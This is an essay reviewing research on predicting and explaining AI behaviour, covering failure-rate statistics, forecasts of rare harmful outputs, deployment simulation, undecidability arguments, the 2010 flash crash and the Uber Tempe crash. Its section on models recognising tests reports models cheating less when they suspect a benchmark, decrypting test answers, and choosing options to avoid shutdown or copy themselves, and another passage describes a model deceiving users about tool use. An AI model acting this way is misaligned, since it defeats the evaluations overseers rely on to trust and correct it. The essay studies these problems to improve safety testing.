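The simplest way to predict how often a system will fail is to test it many times and count the failures. Suppose it completes 10,000 independent trials without failing. If the true probability of failure in each trial is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, and smaller for any higher p. So the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000.

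If testing puts an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on a system's failure rate, a system used a million times a day could still fail about 300 times a day. The true number could also be zero, and the test results can't be used to distinguish between the two. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

Even this bound holds only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and reveal every failure, and if the system does not change afterwards. If testers run 100 scenarios 100 times each, but the system always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 10,000 results count as only 100 trials, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. If whoever checks the results notices only half of the failures, the original bound doubles.

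The other assumptions tend to fail once a system is deployed. People bring tasks the testers never thought of, and some deliberately look for inputs that make the system misbehave. Developers release updates, and systems that keep learning change by themselves. Failures may also cluster, because thousands of copies of the same software share the same faults. An average of 300 failures a day could mean none for months and then tens of thousands in a week.

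### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

A better predictor would use a system's performance on one task to estimate its chances of success on another. Average test scores do this poorly. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a language model that scored 90.5% on one set of mathematics problems and 13.3% on another, although the creators of both sets claimed to test mathematical reasoning.

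Their solution is to rate each question's demands from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a predictor to estimate whether the model would answer a question correctly, using only the ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

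AUROC measures how well a predictor separates the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. It is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question from the first group than to one from the second, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The predictors averaged 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on kinds of task absent from their training and 0.75 on entirely new tests. They also beat a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions, which scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but only 0.79 on new ones.

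This is strong evidence that people can predict success without foreseeing the answer. But on a new test the predictor still ranks about one pair in four the wrong way round. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the preprint of the study, reports that the decline on new tests was largest for models trained to reason at length, at 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The newest models in the study, such as OpenAI's o1, are about two years old. The scales also predict correct answers, not safe behaviour, and don't yet cover robots. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales for safety.

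### Forecasting rare failures

A language model's replies vary by chance, so it may refuse a dangerous request hundreds of times and then comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation to forecast failures. They estimated the probability that each request would get a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the highest in a batch grew steadily with the batch's size. If p is the highest probability to expect among n requests, then −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. The researchers fitted this line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to a much larger number of requests.

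In one study's main experiment, researchers had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then put the requests to several versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used 900 requests to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 requests was to elicit the instructions, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and numbers of requests they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results.

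An error of a factor of ten is large, since a forecast of 1 in 10,000 could mean a true rate of 1 in 1,000. Even a very low rate matters when a system handles many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Still, a rough warning about a failure that has never appeared in testing is much more useful than a test record with no failures.

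The researchers also gave a model 100,000 job descriptions, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions with one option that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where no job description in the small test had made the model prefer the bad option, which are the cases where developers most need a forecast.

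Jones and colleagues only simulated deployment, using more requests of the same kind. This isolates the effect of scale but leaves out changes in what people ask.

### Comparing forecasts with real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with its actual misbehaviour after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To simulate a release, they cut old conversations off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, they repeated the count on real conversations.

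When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. In the cases that allowed a comparison with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses prompts that earlier models handled badly, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the test 54%, barely better than chance. The predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, though this is probably partly because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others.

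A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. The researchers fixed these forecasts before they looked at the real figures, but they used a version of the method that they had updated after GPT-5.4's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

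The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system.

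This method is likely to miss very rare failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Outsiders also lack OpenAI's records. When the researchers used an old public collection of chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, though the predictions were still informative.

Autonomous agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they edit files and send requests to other computers. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model generate the replies of the agent's tools. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator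 could also use the original files, past tool results and read-only network access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests predict a system's behaviour only if it behaves the same way in use, which is doubtful once it can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own sessions. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary test sessions as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Simulated deployments looked much more like real use.

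Models don't always mention that they have noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that all six models it examines have internal signals that differ between test prompts and ordinary ones. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the models' replies would have thought that the newer one was noticing fewer tests.

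A model that recognises a test can also use that knowledge to get the answers. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A high score obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the model searches.

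The most important question for safety tests is whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, though, tests that the newer model recognises could make it seem to cheat about a fifth as often as it otherwise would.

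In Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, another model from that November, investigators studied the model's internal signals and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts. For three earlier models the share was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

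*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models studied made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling an agent what the test was for changed the results substantially, but telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the wrong purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

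A developer therefore can't correct for a model recognising tests by assuming that every test makes the model look better than it is. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use directly, which requires records of how agents behave in real use.

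## Are some systems impossible to explain or predict in principle?

Better records and more realistic tests would improve many forecasts of what AI systems will do, but some researchers argue that certain systems are impossible to predict or explain in principle. They can mean different things by this. A general method of finding the answer may be logically impossible. A method may exist but need more computing power than anyone has. The result may depend on differences too small to measure. Or there may be no answer yet, because it depends on choices people have yet to make.

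### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to what their code looks like, that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

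The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would solve Turing's problem. Suppose that a program is safe if it never sends the command "open the valve", and that a checker can always tell safe programs from unsafe ones. To find out whether some program A stops on a given input, we could write a new program T that runs A on that input, blocks A's output, and then sends "open the valve". If A stops, T sends the command, so T is unsafe. If A runs forever, T never sends it, so T is safe. Checking T would therefore reveal whether A stops. Since no program can determine this in every case, the checker can't exist. With small changes, the same argument works for any other property of behaviour.

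The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a program whose only instruction is "print 7" will never open the valve. A checker can still be useful if it sometimes answers "don't know", or if it rejects everything it can't prove safe, including some harmless programs.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI does what its makers intend. They conclude that engineers should build AI from parts and operations they have already proved acceptable. In their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, they point out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each output, so it always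 stops. If its input is L bits long, a computer could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. But with 300 bits there are already about 2 × 10^90 inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Their less demanding suggestion is a filter that checks each output and replaces an unacceptable one with something harmless. A filter that blocks "open the valve" guarantees that the command never gets through, even though nobody can predict what the network will produce. It does not prevent harm from the commands it permits. An agent that runs a network repeatedly may never stop, though Melo and colleagues note that limiting the number of steps prevents this.

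Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches the much stronger conclusion that AI able to handle any kind of task and rewrite its own code can have a lasting certificate of safety only once its behaviour has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting process to prove that no algorithm can decide for every system whether it will stay safe after its next rewrite.

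This doesn't follow, because the proof assumes a way of rewriting that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and developers can forbid such rewriting. If a system may rewrite everything except the filter in front of the valve, it can keep changing forever without the command getting through. In practice, the hard part would be making sure the system couldn't get round the filter.

### A system whose rules are fully known

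Even a finite system that everyone understands can require too much computation to predict. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. Working backwards from the final positions would reveal the right move in every position, but a computer that handled a billion billion positions a second would need about 3 billion billion years to do it.

In chess, the difficulty is the number of possible games. A single path can also take a long time to follow if there is no shortcut to the end. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through them all.

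His examples include rows of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind. This is Rule 110:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

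If the first row contains a single 1, the pattern grows to the left. Without the 0s on either side, the first six rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

Some rules have shortcuts that let us predict a distant row without working out the rows in between. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 1,024 steps, it is 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. Rule 110 has no such general shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that it is the only one of the 256 rules proved irreducible. We can explain any cell by pointing to the rule's table, but that doesn't help us predict a distant row.

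*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that sufficiently powerful AI will be irreducible and therefore unpredictable. Predicting an irreducible process takes as much computation as running it, but a faster computer can still predict it by running a copy ahead of time. People also rarely need to predict every detail.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested what happens when they ignore some of the detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a rule that predicted the blocks exactly. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, a block stays 1 only if both neighbouring blocks are also 1. The block rule predicts how large solid patches shrink, but not the speckle around them. Israeli and Goldenfeld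 failed with the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, and don't know whether the reason was a lack of computing power or something deeper.

The simplest prediction they found for Rule 110 is that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first row. This reveals little about how the rows develop, but safety engineers often want a guarantee that a particular pattern will never appear, and here one holds for an irreducible system.

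### Small differences and open choices

In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles at every step, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps, since 2^10 is 1,024. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions. People in the office can still forecast the temperature well enough to decide what to wear.

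*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that almost imperceptible changes in an AI system's input can also abruptly change its output, even if the system has stopped learning. This can happen when the training examples were unrepresentative or the system fitted them too closely. Better data and training can reduce the problem, so it is partly a design fault rather than a limit on prediction in general.

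Engineers also can't list every condition that will matter. A human driver decides what to do on the spot, but the makers of a self-driving car have to settle much of this before the car is on the road. The car's physical features may matter in ways its programmers never consider. A pale grey car might hit more pedestrians than an otherwise identical yellow one because people notice it later. Processors slow down when they get hot, so the same car may be worse at recognising a cyclist in summer.

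The parts of the machine also affect one another. A proof that the driving software works assumes that the hardware works, but the software may steer the car somewhere that damages the hardware. This behaviour emerges from the combination, so engineers who studied only one of them could miss it. Much of the car's skill is tacit, meaning nobody has put it into words. A network that learned from examples contains no written definition of a pedestrian for a reviewer to check. People also react to the car. A pedestrian in its path may jump left, jump right or stand still, and a vandal may put stickers on a road sign to fool the cameras.

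Tests could fill many of these gaps, for example by driving a grey car around in July. But the list of things to test is endless, and the paint may not seem important until somebody gets hurt. The pedestrian's jump is a different problem, because that person hasn't yet decided which way to jump when the engineers finish their design.

Learning systems may be unpredictable in a similar way. Van de Poel argues that nobody would need to build one if its development were predictable. This seems right about the details of what a system learns, but not about the results. The makers of a spam filter can't list the words it will come to block, because spammers haven't chosen them yet, but they can reasonably expect it to keep blocking most spam. Engineers may also let a system learn something they could have predicted, because training it takes less work than writing the rules by hand.

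### Yampolskiy on explanation

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of advanced AI will never have an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His main argument has four premises:

1. A large neural network bases a decision on a huge number of factors, perhaps billions.
2. A completely accurate explanation has to include every factor that contributed.
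3. People can understand only a much shorter explanation.
4. Some information has no shorter equivalent.

He supports the last premise by counting. There are 2^N strings of N zeros and ones, but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can give every string its own shorter version. This is correct, but it shows only that some strings cannot be compressed, not that a network's decisions cannot be. A network that performs well has presumably found regularities in its data, and regularities make short descriptions possible.

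The second premise is also doubtful. Yampolskiy imagines a program that judges mortgage applications by a hundred features. If the program explains a decision by naming only the two most important, he says, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 contributed too. But they may have made no difference to the result. If the applicant's income is so low that the program would refuse the loan whatever the other 99 features were, then "your income is too low" is a complete explanation of the refusal.

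Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more careful version. They call an explanation completely faithful if a computer can use it to work out the probability of every output the AI might give. Leaving out small terms, and averaging over the AI's tasks, they show that:

−log Q + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

Here Q is the probability that the AI gives the right answer, so −log Q is small if the AI is good. The complexity, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. It and the length of the explanation are both measured in bits. The inequality holds because someone who has the explanation can use it to reconstruct the AI's probabilities, and then needs only about −log Q more bits to pick out the right answer. The explanation and the extra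 bits together work as a program for producing the answer, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

So if an AI does well at a sufficiently complex task, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. But writing an answer out in full is one way to produce it, so the answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. The inequality may therefore require a long explanation for an essay or an image, but it sets almost no minimum length for explaining a yes-or-no loan decision.

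*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a related result, that any explanation of a whole model that is significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Simplicity is again measured by the length of the shortest program, so a simpler explanation that always matched the model would be a program for the model shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible. Rao also shows that an explanation of the model's behavior in one region of inputs can be much simpler and still be accurate there.

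These proofs are about perfect explanations, and an imperfect one can still be useful. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its application. Whether a partial explanation is useful depends on which situations it gets wrong. A simplified account of a driving program may be good enough if it is wrong only about empty roads, but not if it is wrong only about what the program does when a child runs into the road.

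Yampolskiy first limits his claim to "certain decisions" but concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. The asthma rule in the pneumonia program is a counterexample, because it was both. He also argues that some decisions have no explanation, because an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct and some mathematical truths have no proof. But we can explain why a program did something without proving that it was the right thing to do.

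His point about human ability is more plausible. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If a system solving a harder problem needed 12,000 steps, its explanation might be accurate but too long for anyone to follow.

### Yampolskiy on prediction

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which the definition rules out.

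At best, the argument applies only to someone who predicts every decision by thinking alone. A weak chess player can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Someone with a copy of a chess program can find its move by running it on the same position. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical predictions of a superintelligence's decisions could be better than chance.

People may also predict that a more capable system will succeed, as Deep Blue's programmers did, without knowing how it will do so. Yampolskiy quotes several writers who think parts of a future with superintelligence are predictable. Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligences to behave in some ways that follow from economic rationality, and the physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities.

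Predicting that a system will reach its goal is less reassuring outside chess. We have to know the system's goal, and Yampolskiy points out that most ways of reaching a goal are undesirable. In chess, nobody minds which pieces the winner sacrifices. But a program told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might do so by making it harder for patients to join. The managers could have predicted the shorter list without foreseeing the harm. To prevent it, they would have had to rule out that method in advance.

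Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, though people can make it safer. The same is true of ladders.

### Kroll's reply

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people who call a computer system inscrutable pay too much attention to its inner workings. Somebody built the system for a purpose and decided it was good enough, and other people can examine that decision. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and how anyone knows the system meets the requirements. They can also study its inputs, outputs and effects.

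For example, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that scores how likely people are to be arrested again and helps US officials make bail decisions. Kroll reports that the program wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. ProPublica could detect this without explaining any individual score.

Kroll accepts that there are mathematical limits on analysing software, but thinks designers can work around them. For instance, a program that uses random numbers can record them so investigators can replay what it did. He calls it malpractice if a system should be reproducible and isn't. Doctors, similarly, have to meet a standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome.

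This is a good answer to a company that says nobody can judge its system because nobody understands it. It works best for systems with a definite purpose, such as scoring loan applications. A specification is much harder to write for a general-purpose agent that edits code, answers emails and books flights. Its makers have to rely heavily on tests to decide whether it is fit for use, and the agent may detect that it is being tested.

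Kroll also says that designers consider the behaviour of anything they build, which is too strong. The claim fits harm caused by a lack of due care, but not harm that reasonable care would have missed, such as the effect of satellite navigation on people's sense of direction.

### Absolute limits and matters of cost

Some of these limits are absolute. No program can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. If a model's description is already as short as possible, no simpler model can match it on every input. Engineers also can't look up a choice that nobody has made yet.

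With enough time and resources, engineers could check every input to a finite system, run an irreducible process to the end or measure conditions more precisely. Some of these tasks would take so much work that they are impossible in practice, since nobody will ever check 2^300 inputs. But the work required also depends on what engineers build and what they need to know about it. If they can't check a whole network, they may still be able to check a filter that blocks one dangerous command, provided that somebody has realised the command is dangerous.

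## Do explainability and predictability together prevent unintended consequences?

Explanations and forecasts can make up for each other's weaknesses. Doctors caught the asthma mistake by reading the program's rules, while finding the mole program's fault would take a table of error rates. A sensible response to critics of either is therefore to ask for both. A system that people can both explain and predict should be safer than one they can't, but it can still cause some unintended harm.

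### Four real systems

The table gives one real system for each combination, with some of the harm that remained or could remain.

| | Predictable | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | A futures exchange's automatic trading pause. Prices kept collapsing in markets that the rule didn't cover. | A program that sold futures in proportion to trading volume. It helped to set off a market crash. |
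| Hard to explain | Software that listens for cardiac arrest in emergency calls. It misses some cases, and operators may listen less carefully. | A language model retrained on risky financial data. It began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. |

Both systems in the top row were operating during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the pause, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange used to protect trading in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. If a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting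 price.

Anyone who reads this rule can explain a pause and say what would trigger one. The rule worked on 6 May. E-mini trading stopped at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, and the price stabilised when trading resumed. But many individual shares and funds went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, many of them for ordinary investors. The pause didn't cause those losses, but it couldn't prevent them either.

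The selling program belonged to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it already owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long it took. For example, if 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, it would try to sell 900. This rule is easy to explain, but the trading volume depended on everybody else in the market, so when the program started at 2:32, nobody could predict how fast it would sell or what price it would get. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

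The emergency-call software is the reverse. A service that knows the software recognises 93% of cardiac arrests can expect it to miss about seven in every hundred, even if nobody can explain why it misses them. The language-model experiment was designed to produce bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, so the researchers knew to measure it. A developer who had retrained a model in the same way before anyone knew of the effect would not have known how often the model behaved badly, and would have had little reason to check.

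A system's place in the table depends on what people want to know about it. Anyone could have predicted the selling program's share of the trading, for instance, but not how fast it would sell. Good records can also move a system from the right-hand column to the left.

### The argument that both are not enough

The argument has four premises:

1. Explanations mostly come after the system has acted.
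2. Forecasts cover only the results that somebody chose to measure.
3. Neither explanations nor forecasts settle what depends on later choices by other people, or on other systems.
4. When a system runs unsupervised, there may be nobody in a position to use the knowledge in time.

It follows that a system can be explainable and predictable, by any standard engineers could realistically meet, and still cause harm that nobody intended. If "predictable" meant that people could foresee every effect a system will ever have, unforeseen harm would be impossible by definition, but nobody has that kind of knowledge of a self-driving car, let alone of a market. Explanations and forecasts could still prevent most harm. How much harm remains depends on the extent to which the premises are true.

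The premise about explanations is the weakest as it stands, because a good explanation of how a system works also yields predictions. Explanations of particular actions mostly come afterwards, but a general explanation, such as the formula for apartment prices, gives conditional predictions. For example, if an apartment has extra bathrooms, the estimate will be too high, though someone still has to think of that case.

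The obvious objection to the premise about forecasts is that people can measure more things. One of the ambitious examples in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is a forecast of how dependent a person will become on a chatbot over a long period, using a score that includes mental health and the loss of the ability to solve problems alone. Researchers could have tracked the effect of satellite navigation on people's sense of direction in the same way. But someone has to suspect an effect before choosing to measure it, and a predictor needs past cases to learn from. Explanations can help people suspect an effect. Once doctors had read the asthma rule, they knew which patients' results to check. This seems to be the best reason for wanting both explainability and predictability. Together they leave fewer harms unmeasured, but some remain, because an explanation draws attention only to factors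 that somebody recognises as worrying.

Aggregate forecasts offer the best objection to the premise about other people's choices. A city can estimate how many pedestrians will be injured next year, although the injuries will result from thousands of decisions that nobody has made yet, and the estimate can justify a lower speed limit. It works because next year's decisions will probably resemble last year's. A new kind of system has no such history, and it may change the habits that forecasters rely on. Aggregate forecasts also help little with a single decision that affects many people at once, such as Cambridge Analytica's decision to use Facebook data for political targeting.

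The last premise faces the strongest objection, which is that automatic monitors can use the knowledge when no person is there. The exchange's pause, for example, took effect faster than a trader could have read a warning. But somebody had to foresee the dangerous pattern to write the rule, and a monitor that acts by itself is another unsupervised system with its own errors.

An example with invented numbers shows why those errors are hard to avoid. Suppose a self-driving car meets one real emergency in every 1,000 hours of driving. Its detector recognises every emergency but also raises a false alarm every ten hours. If the car brakes hard at every alarm, it will make 100 needless emergency stops for each useful one, and another driver may run into the back of it. The developers could make the detector less sensitive or have the car wait for confirmation before it brakes, but either change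 could be fatal in a real emergency.

A defender of transparency who relies on monitors has also changed the claim to say that knowledge prevents harm when somebody has connected it to a way to stop the system. This is much more plausible than the claim that knowledge alone prevents harm, and the four premises do little to refute it. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) reaches a related conclusion about trust. After examining attempts to make opaque, unsupervised systems explainable, he suggests that people should concentrate on making the whole social and technical setting of AI trustworthy, and not only the machine.

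### When two methods miss the same hazards

Adding forecasts to explanations may also help less than people hope. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system has 100 hazards. Engineers who study explanations of it find 60 of them, and testers who try to predict its failures also find 60. How many they find between them depends on how many are on both lists:

| Hazards on both lists | Hazards found in total | Hazards missed |
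|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 36 | 84 | 16 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 |

The figure of 84 applies if the two groups' misses are independent, because the testers then miss 40% of the 40 hazards that the engineers missed, which leaves 16. The second search adds nothing if both groups miss the same 40 hazards, but together they find every hazard if they miss entirely different ones.

Engineers and testers will probably miss many of the same problems, because they often work for the same company, use the same records and imagine the same situations. If nobody considers that a person might cross the road away from a marked crossing, engineers won't ask how a self-driving car's software would interpret that person, and testers won't include the situation in their tests. Companies could reduce the overlap by giving the two jobs to people with different backgrounds and data.

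Real engineers don't know the total is 100, but they can try to estimate it with a method ecologists use to count fish. If the two lists are independent, the total should be roughly the product of their lengths divided by the number of hazards on both. With 36 shared hazards, that gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is right. But if the groups have the same blind spots and produce identical lists, it gives 60 × 60 / 60 = 60, and they would conclude that they had found every hazard when they had missed 40. Agreement between explanations and forecasts is therefore reassuring only if the two could easily have disagreed.

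Some of the hazards found may also go unfixed. If the company fixes three-quarters of the 84 hazards the two groups find, it removes 63 and leaves 37 of the original 100. The count also gives every hazard equal weight, though the ones nobody found could be the worst.

### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account of the Uber crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It corrects two points in the account by Wheeler, who relied on the preliminary report. The crash happened on 18 March 2018, not in March 2019, and Uber's software did have a limited ability to brake in an emergency.

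Because Uber was worried about false alarms, its software waited one second before responding to an emergency it had detected. This gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over. The software would then brake hard only if doing so within its limits could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The emergency braking built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, was off because its radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other.

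The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. So although she was walking steadily across the road, the software never identified that she was crossing. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. After the one-second delay, the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds to go, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

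Investigators could therefore explain the crash almost completely. Nobody could have predicted that this woman would cross at that moment, but the type of failure was predictable. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from crossings, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies. The software, however, wasn't designed to account for people crossing there. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and could track their movement. The NTSB considers this a risk that Uber should have anticipated and managed.

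Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind, and no Uber car hit a pedestrian. A forecast based on those figures would have been mostly about rear-end collisions. A company with that record might well worry more that its cars would brake too often than too little.

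The car also had a human operator whose job was to prevent a crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, but the operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Her inattention was fairly predictable, since decades of research have found that people are bad at watching automated systems for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and about five months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

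The crash is good evidence that people can fail to use knowledge they already have. It is weaker evidence that explanation and prediction are insufficient in principle, because much of what Uber needed to know was available. In van de Poel's terms, Uber's failure was largely a lack of due care.

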